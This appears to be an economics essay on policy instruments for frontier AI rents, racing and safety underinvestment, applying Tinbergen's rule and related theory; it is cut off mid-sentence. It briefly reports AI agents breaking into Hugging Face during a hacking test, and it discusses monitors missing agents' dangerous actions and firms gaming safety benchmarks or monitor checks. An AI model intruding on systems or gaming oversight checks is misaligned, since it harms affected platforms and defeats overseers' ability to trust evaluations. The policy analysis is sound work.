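# Separate policy instruments for AI rents, racing and safety underinvestment

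## The three aims and why they are argued over together

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Few other firms can afford the computing power needed to train a competitive model. Governments face demands to do three things about these companies: collect a share of their exceptional profits for the public, slow a dangerous race between them, and correct their underspending on safety. Proposals to tax AI often have more than one of these aims, and their supporters do not always say which comes first.

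### Rents and normal returns

Investors put money into a risky company only if they expect enough profit to make it worth choosing over other investments. Economists call that minimum, adjusted for risk, the normal return. A rent is any profit above the normal return, so even a large profit may not be a rent.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between profit and rent. Investors can put $10 billion into training a model, with an even chance that the project fails and pays nothing. For a project like this they want an expected return of 10 percent, or $11 billion back on average, so success must pay $22 billion. Suppose it pays $30 billion. The profit is then $20 billion, but $12 billion of that only compensates investors for tying up their money and risking all of it. The remaining $8 billion is rent.

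If the investors know from the start that the government will take $4 billion of the $30 billion, success leaves them $26 billion, the average is $13 billion, and they still invest. If they know it will take $10 billion, the average drops to $10 billion and they don't invest. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center in Washington, Gordon and Patel say that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. They also warn that the present tax system captures such windfalls badly and that real revenue may be years away.

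It is reasonable to expect rents in frontier AI, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to millions of customers. The owner of the best model can therefore charge well above the cost of each answer, at least until a rival catches up. Anthropic's figures are partial evidence of this. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in computing costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), whereas at the end of 2025 its revenue had not covered those costs.

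Share prices support the same conclusion. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money raised before it at $141 billion. Investors have therefore put in about $220 billion, and the market values the company at almost seven times that. Part of the gap compensates early backers for the risk that Anthropic would fail, like the $12 billion in the invented case. The share price also reflects only what buyers expect, and three weeks before the listing Tully reported an anticipated value of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion.

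The companies' present finances are much less impressive. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. OpenAI's results support this. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), while its operating loss exceeded $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure. Press reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1* give a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment resulting from the company's rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, but Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and other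 items, shows an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable based on its cash flow, while Ramzanali's view that it is unprofitable is consistent with its operating loss.

Neither verdict settles whether there is a rent. That depends on the return over the whole life of the investment, which half a year of accounts cannot show. This is especially true for a company with $630 billion in computing contracts, 70 percent of which Tully estimates it cannot cancel.

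Marsden (2026), in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*, reports that California's revenue projections rose by $53 billion over a three-year budget window, largely because of AI-driven capital gains. This is compatible with Ramzanali's claim that AI contributes little to the tax base, because Ramzanali's evidence is mostly about federal tax on company profits, while California is collecting from shareholders and highly paid employees. A state can therefore gain revenue from an AI boom without a tax aimed at developers' rents.

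### Harm to others, racing and safety

A tax on rents is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. Governments also use taxes to change what people do, and Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the excise on gasoline as an example. The usual justification is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the activity. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, count job loss and environmental damage among the negative externalities of AI. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou and set equal to the harm done to others.

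Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a training run would earn its developer $50 million and do $80 million of expected damage to other people. Without a tax, the developer goes ahead, and society is $30 million worse off. With a tax of $80 million, the developer drops the run. If a different run would earn $100 million and do the same damage, its developer pays the tax and goes ahead, as it should, because the earnings exceed the damage. A Pigouvian tax succeeds when it stops the first run, even though it then raises no revenue from it.

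Racing is the extra money developers spend on speed to beat rivals, beyond what they would spend if their rivals slowed down too. Suppose two companies each spend an extra billion dollars to release a model three months sooner. They finish in the same order as before, both are a billion dollars poorer, and everyone else has three months less to prepare. Each company's haste harms both its rival and the public. A developer that hurries only because customers are waiting is not racing in this sense.

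The best-known complaint about racing comes from Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* (September 2026) that other major developers backed the call. None of this measures how much racing there is, and a chief executive has an interest in seeing competitors slow down. Anthropic's prospectus is in some ways better evidence, since securities law penalises companies for misleading investors. On Mowshowitz's reading of it, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that would slow down with its rivals but not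 alone fits the definition of racing.

Critics mostly attack the remedy. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for the firms already there, which would protect their rents. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objects in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxing AI would slow it in the United States and send development elsewhere. Both objections could be right even if the race is real and wasteful.

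Safety underinvestment is the gap between what a developer spends on safety and what would be worth spending if it bore all the harm. Suppose a test costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, of which only $6 million would fall on the developer. By skipping the test, the developer saves a net $4 million, but society as a whole loses a net $20 million. Even a developer that is neither reckless nor badly informed will skip the test if it counts only its own costs.

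The size of the possible harm to outsiders is a matter of judgement. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. He gives no calculation for that figure, but a loss that large would fall mostly on people who had no part in building the system.

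Competition can also encourage safety work. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to win recruits and customers. His evidence is his experience of hiring, where he has seen other companies take an interest in a responsible practice after a few candidates told them it was why they chose Anthropic. If the effect is strong, the safety gap is smaller than the example with the test suggests. The effect is unlikely to close the gap, because recruits and customers reward only the safety work they can see, and everyone else has no say.

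Racing and safety underinvestment are separate problems, although a hurried developer does have less time for testing. A developer with no rivals could still skip the $10 million test, and a developer could race even while spending generously on safety. Amodei asks both for investment in preventing risks and for a slower pace, so that prevention has time to catch up.

### Thirty-four taxes and no agreed purpose

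The 2026 tax debate has produced plenty of instruments, meaning things a government can set directly, such as a tax rate or a cap. Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI, in six groups.

| Group | Number of taxes | Who pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax, water fee, property tax |
| Chips | 2 | Data center operators, chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee |
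| Data | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Data tax, surveillance data tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Token tax, windfall profits tax, public ownership |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs | Value-added tax, higher capital gains tax |

The purposes are nearly as varied. Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, make companies pay a fair share, charge data centers for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check concentrated power. He recommends no single approach. His list covers the three aims unevenly. A windfall profits tax explicitly targets exceptional profit, and public ownership would reach it by giving the public shares. Discouraging speculative investment is fairly close to slowing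 a race. Safety spending appears in neither his summary of purposes nor any of the 34 headings, which is perhaps unsurprising, since a tax is an awkward way to increase something.

Politicians mix the aims too. In Roll Call's survey of Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the energy that data centers use and spend the money on health care, jobs and education. Representative Greg Casar wants a tax on tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Senator Josh Hawley, asked about taxing AI companies, called the effort "not bad" and went on to talk about guardrails. Amodei has called for a more robust tax policy on grounds of inequality, but he proposes a different instrument against racing, legislation with speed limits. A group of law professors has proposed that AI companies pay tax in their own shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has turned the plan into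 a bill. Their LPE Project article, *What a tax on AI can teach the left*, calls it a "two-birds-with-one stone" chance to give the public both revenue and a voice inside the firms.

A tax can reasonably have several aims, but supporters who want different things from it cannot agree on whether it has worked or which way to move the rate. If a token tax raises a lot of money because companies go on using AI as before, it serves those who wanted to fund a jobs programme but not those who wanted to slow the industry. Gordon and Patel complain that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had said what they were trying to accomplish and what a tax could do about it. They propose taxing income from capital more effectively across the whole economy. That follows from the goals they consider, which are protecting workers and reducing the federal debt, but it would not obviously slow a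 race or pay for a safety test. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper by Faivre and Cen whose abstract appeared on TaxProf Blog, argues more generally that policymakers should match each tax to a specific harm and objective.

There is some reason to hope that a single tax could address all three problems, because they are linked. Large expected rents give developers a reason to race, and racing takes time and money away from safety. A tax on the winner's profits might therefore slow the race while raising revenue, which could pay for safety work. But according to a rule from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. Can one tax on frontier developers collect their rents, slow their racing and bring their safety spending up to the right level? If not, what combination of policies should be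 used?

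## Count the independent instruments against the targets

The economist Jan Tinbergen published a general account of how to plan policy, *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, in 1952. In his terms, a target is a measurable outcome that the government wants to bring to a chosen level, such as employment or the trade balance. Economists usually put the instruments into a model and calculate the outcomes. Tinbergen explained in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952) that a government has to work in the opposite direction, starting from the outcomes it wants and solving the same equations for the instruments.

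### Two targets and three taxes

Suppose a government has two targets for frontier AI: extra revenue, measured in billions of dollars a year, and a slower race, measured in points on an agreed scale of pace. It is considering three taxes, including a compute levy, which is a charge per unit of computing power used to train or run AI models. The table shows the effect of raising each tax by one step, using numbers invented for illustration.

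| Tax | Revenue added ($ billion) | Cut in pace (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute levy | 6 | 3 |
| Data center electricity tax | 4 | 2 |
| Rent tax | 5 | 0 |

If c, e and r are the number of steps of each tax, the table amounts to two equations:

revenue = 6c + 4e + 5r

cut in pace = 3c + 2e

The government wants to raise $20 billion and cut the pace by 6 points. Two steps of the compute levy cut the pace by 6 points but raise only $12 billion. Raising the levy enough to bring in $20 billion would cut the pace by 10 points. Adding the electricity tax doesn't help, because it also raises $2 billion for every point it takes off the pace. Any mixture of the two that cuts the pace by 6 points raises $12 billion, so for these targets they count as one instrument. The rent tax raises money without changing the pace, so adding 1.6 steps of it to two steps of the compute levy brings in the remaining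 $8 billion and meets both targets.

The table can be written as a matrix with one column for each instrument and one row for each target. A set of columns is independent if no column can be made by scaling and adding the others. The government can reach any values it chooses for its targets only if the matrix has as many independent columns as there are targets. The number of independent columns is called the rank, and here it is two, although there are three taxes. With two targets, a pair of instruments can be checked quickly by multiplying their entries diagonally and subtracting one product from the other. The compute levy and the electricity tax give 6 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 0, so they count as one instrument. The compute levy and the rent tax give 6 × 0 − 5 × 3 = −15, and they count as two because the result isn't zero.

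Tinbergen called a policy inconsistent when no setting of the instruments meets all the targets, and indeterminate when many settings do. (The abstract of his article attaches these labels to the wrong cases, apparently by a slip: it is too many equations, not too few, that produce a contradiction.)

The rule still allows one tax to meet two targets in some cases. A government that happened to want $12 billion and a cut of 6 points could get both from the compute levy alone. A single tax can also work if the targets are minimums. At 3⅓ steps, the compute levy raises the full $20 billion and cuts pace by more than the 6 points required. That is a good solution if the extra slowing does no harm, but Senator Rounds and others who fear losing AI development to other countries would say it does. A supporter of a single tax therefore has to argue either that the right amounts of revenue and slowing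 happen to go together, or that overshooting one of them does little harm.

Even with enough instruments, the government may not be able to meet all its targets. If it wanted the same cut in pace but only $9 billion, the equations would give a rent tax of minus 0.6 steps, which is a payment to developers in proportion to their rents. Few legislatures would vote for such a payment. When an instrument reaches a limit like this, the government must find another instrument or give up a target. The equations also assume that each step of a tax has the same effect, which is reasonable for small changes but not for a tax high enough to drive training abroad.

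A third target, safety effort, needs a third independent instrument, and none of the taxes in the table affects safety effort. A safety subsidy pays developers for each dollar they spend on qualifying safety work. Suppose each step of the subsidy adds 4 points of safety effort and costs $2 billion. To add 8 points, the government needs two steps, which cost $4 billion. It must then raise the rent tax from 1.6 steps to 2.4 to keep revenue at $20 billion. Even with one instrument for each target, the government can't choose the rent tax without knowing the size of the subsidy. Such cross-effects, the effects of an instrument on targets other than its own, are normal in economic policy.

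### When separate instruments act as one

Two instruments can pass the test and still be too similar to use separately. Suppose the electricity tax cuts pace by 2.1 points per step instead of 2. In theory, the government could now raise $20 billion and cut pace by 6 points without a rent tax, but it would need 30 steps of the compute levy and an electricity subsidy of 40 steps. If the true figure were 2, pace would fall by 10 points instead of 6. Nobody knows the effects of an AI tax to within 5%, so instruments need to differ considerably to be safely counted as separate.

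Whether two policies differ enough to count as separate instruments depends on the targets. Tobin (1990) argued in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* that fiscal policy (government taxing and spending) and monetary policy (mainly interest rates) cannot deliver both full employment and stable prices, because they move the two outcomes in the same proportion, apart from small and temporary effects through exchange rates. But the mix of the two policies affects how national output is divided between investment and consumption. They therefore count as one instrument for a government that targets employment and prices, but as two for one that targets total demand and investment. Similarly, the compute levy and the electricity tax might become separate instruments if the government added a target for strain on local power grids.

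Targets can also be linked to each other. *The Burden of the Debt and Functional Finance*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) website, calls this the "common funnel" problem. In its example, government spending and the money supply both affect inflation only by changing total output. If a government aims spending at output and the money supply at inflation, each policy will disrupt the other. The same problem would arise in AI if developers neglected safety only because they were rushing. Every policy would then affect safety effort only by changing the pace of development, so no number of instruments could move the two separately. But the link is probably only partial, since even a developer without rivals can neglect safety.

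### Approximate targets and uncertain effects

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1956), an article with the same title as Tinbergen's book, Henri Theil, Tinbergen's successor in Rotterdam, praised the analysis as simple and well suited to further development. Theil developed it by dropping the requirement that policy hit its targets exactly. The government instead writes down a loss function, a formula for how bad each miss is, and chooses the instruments that minimize the total loss. The usual formula squares the misses, so that one large miss is worse than several small ones.

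Take the government that wants $20 billion and a cut of 6 points, and suppose it has only the compute levy. It gives a squared miss on pace four times the weight of a squared miss on revenue:

loss = (revenue − 20)² + 4 × (cut in pace − 6)²

The best setting is 2⅔ steps, which raises $16 billion and cuts pace by 8 points. It misses both targets, and the loss is 16 + 16 = 32. If the government also has the rent tax, it can hit both targets and reduce the loss to zero. Theil's approach therefore lets a government manage with too few instruments, but the shortage still causes a measurable loss. The government must also decide how many billions of dollars a point of pace is worth.

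If the government is unsure only about outside events, such as how fast the industry would have moved anyway, it should set its instruments as though its best forecast were certain. If it is unsure how strongly developers will respond to an instrument, it should use that instrument more cautiously, because using it more strongly also magnifies the error. Suppose each step of the compute levy cuts pace by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the government cares only about the 6-point target. Two steps would hit the target on average, but the expected squared miss is smallest at 1.8 steps, where the average cut is 5.4 points.

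Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, also concluded that when responses are uncertain, the best policy will in general use all the available instruments, even for a single target. Suppose the electricity tax cuts pace by 2 points per step on average, also with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors about the two taxes are unrelated. The best combination is about 1.3 steps of the compute levy and 0.9 of the electricity tax, which reduces the expected squared miss from 3.6 to about 2.6. The electricity tax added nothing when the government knew its effects exactly, but it is useful under uncertainty. Tobin compares this to an investor who spreads money over several assets.

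The benefit depends on the errors being at least partly unrelated. Both taxes make computing power more expensive, and the main unknown may be how much developers cut back in response. If so, a government that has misjudged one tax has probably misjudged the other in the same direction, and combining them gives little protection. A limit on training runs might complement the levy better, since it doesn't rely on developers' response to a price. Brainard's result is a reason to use more instruments than targets, so it doesn't support relying on a single tax.

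### Which instrument to pair with which target

Tinbergen's rule concerns whether a solution exists. Governments rarely know enough to calculate that solution in one step, and different offices often control different instruments, each adjusting its own when it misses its target. Mundell's *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962) showed that this trial and error can move a country towards the solution or away from it, depending on which office is responsible for which target.

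Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate that wanted full employment and a balance between the money entering and leaving. Its instruments were the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. Raising either one reduces spending at home, and therefore imports. A higher interest rate also attracts capital from abroad. If it didn't, the two instruments would work only through spending and would count as one. Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit. If it raises the budget surplus to reduce the payments deficit, it creates unemployment. If it then lowers the interest rate to reduce unemployment, capital leaves and the payments deficit ends up larger than at the start. Repeating these steps makes matters worse. If the country instead uses the interest rate for the payments deficit and the budget for employment, the payments deficit shrinks with each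 round.

Mundell's rule pairs each instrument with the target on which it has the most influence, relative to its influence on the other target. The instrument with the larger absolute effect on a target may not have the larger relative effect. In the AI example, the compute levy raises $6 billion per step and the rent tax raises $5 billion. Suppose the rent tax also slows the race by half a point per step, because it shrinks the winner's prize. The levy then raises $2 billion for each point of pace it removes, and the rent tax raises $10 billion. Mundell's rule therefore assigns the levy to pace and the rent tax to revenue.

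In the next table, two offices take turns, each adjusting its tax until it meets its own target. Both targets are met at 1.67 steps of the compute levy and 2 steps of the rent tax. The office that controls the levy moves first, which is the pace office in the left-hand pair of columns and the revenue office in the right-hand pair.

| Round | Levy for pace | Rent tax for revenue | Levy for revenue | Rent tax for pace |
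|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 3.33 | −8 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.92 | 10.00 | −48 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 43.33 | −248 |

The first arrangement almost reaches the solution in three rounds. The second gives absurd results from the start, because the pace office has to make huge changes in the rent tax to get a small effect, and each change wrecks the revenue office's plans. A real government would stop long before a levy of 43 steps, but milder versions of the same mistake could go unnoticed for years.

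Pairing instruments with targets matters less if one authority knows the instruments' effects and sets them together than if, for example, a legislature controls tax rates and a regulator controls limits on training. Mundell and Brainard are compatible because an office can have the main responsibility for one target while other instruments also contribute to it.

### Correcting a problem at its source

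Pairing helps a government use the instruments it has, while the targeting principle helps it decide which ones to create. Under this principle, a government should correct a market failure with the instrument that acts most directly on the failure's source. Jagdish Bhagwati and other trade economists developed the principle in the 1960s, and Avinash Dixit later applied it to taxation more generally.

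The standard examples come from tariffs. Suppose steel companies train workers who then leave for other industries. The companies train too few people because they pay for the training while others get much of the benefit. A tariff on foreign steel would help, since domestic companies would produce more and train more, but it would also make steel more expensive for every car maker and builder. A subsidy for producing steel avoids the higher price but pays for extra steel that nobody needed. A subsidy for training avoids both problems because it increases training directly.

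The principle counts against taxing AI racing indirectly. A developer can respond to an electricity tax by buying more efficient chips and racing as hard as before. This saves electricity, but if the government's aim was to slow the race, it has imposed a cost for little benefit.

The principle holds only if the government can observe the source and act on it at reasonable cost. A training subsidy is no use if steel companies can relabel ordinary wages as training. Other market failures can also change the ranking if the government leaves them uncorrected. A charge aimed precisely at racing might lead developers to recover the money by cutting safety work, so a less precise instrument could do better overall. Subsidies also have to be funded by taxes, which discourage useful activity elsewhere.

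Agnar Sandmo dealt with the revenue problem in a 1975 paper on optimal taxation. His government has to raise money by taxing goods, and one of the goods harms third parties. It might seem that the government should also tax whatever people use together with the harmful good, such as cars if the problem is gasoline. Sandmo found that it need not. In simplified form, his result is:

tax on the harmful good = (1 − m) × revenue term + m × damage

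tax on any other good = (1 − m) × revenue term

The revenue term tends to be higher for goods that people keep buying when the price rises. The weight m is one divided by the marginal cost of public funds, which is what it costs society to raise one more dollar in tax, including the useful activity that the tax discourages. The damage, which is the harm done by one more unit, appears only in the formula for the harmful good. Economists call this the additivity property because the corrective part is added to a tax that the government would want anyway.

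Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) give a numerical example of the weight. If a tonne of carbon does $33 of damage and raising a dollar of revenue costs society $1.30, the corrective tax is $33 divided by 1.3, or about $25. They present this as the conventional view and then dispute the size of the corrective part, which stays on the polluting good either way. Cremer, Gahvari and Ladoux (1998), in *Externalities and Optimal Taxation*, found the same separation when tax rates can vary with the amount bought. The separation applies only to the formulas, so the actual rate on cars may still change when the government taxes gasoline, because people's purchases change.

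Sandmo's result offers only limited guidance on AI. It requires a government that can tax the harmful good itself, but racing is not a good that anyone sells. It also assumes that every unit of the good is equally harmful, whereas a compute levy would charge the same for computing power whether a developer used it to beat a rival or to test a model for dangerous faults. Finally, the result concerns goods that consumers buy, and computing power is mostly a business input. The result still supports a presumption that a government with a reasonably direct charge on racing should not add a second charge for racing to its tax on profits.

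### Matching AI taxes to purposes

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reaches a similar position through practical tax design. It gives three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund public oversight. The reason should determine the tax base, which is what the government measures and taxes. A corrective tax needs a base that is close to the harm and that the taxpayer can still reduce. A redistributive tax can use profits or revenue, because the gains appear there. A tax that funds oversight can use whatever creates the need for it, such as very large training runs.

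Small differences in what is taxed can change behaviour a great deal. Faivre and Cen compare a tax on the electricity a data center uses, which encourages efficiency, with a tax on the capacity it reserves from the grid, which encourages steady, predictable demand. A tax on tokens would reach customers' use of AI but miss much of the training that produces new models, so it targets the wrong stage if the purpose is to slow a race to train better models.

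They say a tax on windfall profits can take money from the firms that gain most from large models, including models whose harms are too diffuse to trace. But the tax does not put a price on any particular harmful act, so a developer that takes dangerous shortcuts pays no more than one that earns the same profit safely. They also suggest lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms might learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much.

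That suggestion shows why counting laws is the wrong way to count instruments. A profit tax with a safety discount has two settings, the rate and the size of the discount, and the government can change one without the other. A profit tax that pays for safety grants also has two, the rate and the amount of the grants, and money given to developers can't go to schools or debt reduction. Supporters of "one tax" for rents and safety are often proposing two instruments in one bill, which is consistent with Tinbergen's rule if the settings really have different effects.

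Faivre and Cen do not count instruments against targets and decline to recommend a particular set of taxes, but combining their matching with Tinbergen's rule gives a provisional design for frontier AI: a tax base near profits to collect rents, a tax base near spending on speed to slow racing, and a payment or requirement tied to safety work. These three instruments would probably be independent, since a developer could change its safety work without changing its profits or its pace by any fixed amount. But a tax office could not yet measure "spending on speed" or "safety work".

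## Define each target so that it can be measured

### Rents: what investors expected and what they got

Whether a profit counts as rent depends on what return investors expected when they invested, but a tax office sees only the realized return. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a high realized return may be compensation for risk.

The invented project from earlier costs $10 billion, pays $30 billion if it succeeds, and has to return $11 billion on average. If investors gave it an even chance of success, they expected $15 billion, of which $4 billion was rent. The expected rent falls to zero when the chance of success is about 37 percent. If investors gave it one chance in three, they expected only $10 billion and should not have invested. A successful developer's accounts show $10 billion going out and $30 billion coming in either way, so the expected rent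 can't be calculated from the accounts alone.

One solution is to measure a whole generation of projects together, including the failures. Ten such projects, five of them successful, cost $100 billion and bring in $150 billion. Of the $50 billion difference, $10 billion is the normal return and $40 billion is rent. Counting only the five winners would show a profit of $100 billion. This method is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are too few developers for luck to average out, and failed companies tend to stop publishing results.

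Growth also distorts the accounts. Suppose each model earns twice its cost a year later, while the developer quadruples its spending every year. A developer that spent $1 billion last year takes in $2 billion this year, spends $4 billion on the next model and reports a $2 billion loss, even though every model is profitable. Actual spending has grown at about that rate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money goes to serving existing customers, which is a running cost rather than an investment. An outsider needs to know the split to judge whether the models pay for themselves.

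Revenue is easier to find but is a poor measure of rent. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI contributed to that growth but lost more than its revenue in the third quarter.

A better measure tracks each developer's cash over many years. The tax office adds up what the developer has spent on its frontier business, subtracts what the business has earned, and adds a normal return to the remaining balance each year. Earnings after the balance reaches zero count as rent. This method requires separate books for frontier AI, which would be difficult at a company like Google, and an agreed rate of return. It also overstates the rents of developers that succeeded partly by luck, unless it includes the losses of those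 that failed. The government can then set its target as an amount of annual tax revenue from these rents.

### Pace, and how much of it is racing

Nobody can observe what developers would spend on speed if their rivals slowed down too, so a government that wants to measure racing has to start with the actual pace of development.

Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, is an obvious candidate for measuring the pace of progress. Outsiders can estimate how much computing capacity developers have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for five leading developers, including the capacity they rent. But better algorithms can speed up progress even if training compute keeps growing at the same rate.

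Release dates are even easier to collect, but a developer can use a model internally long before selling it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. A penalty based on release dates would also encourage developers to keep models in-house.

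A third candidate is the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Such answers greatly overstate the pace of research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, considered researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. A standard formula raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of their time, which gives an overall speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code. Even then, the researchers may have to wait for training runs, and some of their extra experiments will lead nowhere.

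METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of AI progress from inside a developer. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI's help with research explained about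 80 percent of the acceleration.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. A government that wanted to hold progress below 1.5 times its earlier rate could not tell from these figures whether Anthropic had exceeded the limit. Better tests would help only for a while, because models keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, which left METR unable to put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

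The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. That reason is sensible for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions make the measure hard to use in law. Anthropic also decided what METR could see. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, which would be relevant to two of the government's three targets.

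A faster pace doesn't prove more racing, either. If better tools double the speed of research at no extra cost, the pace doubles while spending on speed stays the same. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that spending played a larger role than METR's 80 percent figure suggests, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling effective labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. On this account, AI's direct contribution explains less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute used for experiments.

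If Tadepalli is right, an auditor could track much of the acceleration by measuring computing use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job their chips run, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too easy to cheat, for example by mislabeling work or moving it to computers outside the count, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

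They illustrate their scheme with a developer that cuts capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of its computing. If the developer's total computing quadrupled in the meantime, it would still be doing about a fifth more capabilities work than before. A target for pace should therefore be an amount of computing rather than a share.

To estimate how much of that amount is due to racing, a government could look at what developers do when a rival has a setback. If they keep spending as before, rivalry probably isn't driving them. The government could also ask developers for confidential plans for what they would do if everyone slowed down, though a developer that expected a limit would have reason to slant its answer. For now, the practical target is the amount of computing that the leading developers use to advance capabilities, and how much of it is excessive remains a matter of judgment.

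### Safety effort, and how much would be enough

Spending is the natural measure of safety effort, but someone has to decide which spending counts as safety. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic classified the work itself. It also cautioned that the share doesn't represent its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

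Counting safety staff would capture work that needs little computing. But headcount means less as AI takes over research, and Anthropic says that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. (Claude also did the grading.)

Test results are closer to what the public cares about, although they can be ambiguous. Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' actions in August. Either the agents rarely attempted anything dangerous or the monitor missed most of their dangerous actions. An outside tester could check which by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches. A developer can't improve that catch rate by relabeling its spending, but it might tune its monitor to the violations it expects the tester to plant.

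These metrics describe a developer's safety effort, whereas underinvestment is the gap between that effort and the effort that would be worthwhile. An assessor could estimate the gap by listing the safety measures a developer has not taken and adding up the cost of those that would prevent more harm than they cost. The hypothetical $10 million test that prevents $30 million of harm would add $10 million to the gap. For catastrophes, however, nobody has reliable figures for the harm each measure would prevent.

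Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, therefore starts from the whole economy. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what share of GDP, s, people should spend to make extinction less likely, and derives the condition

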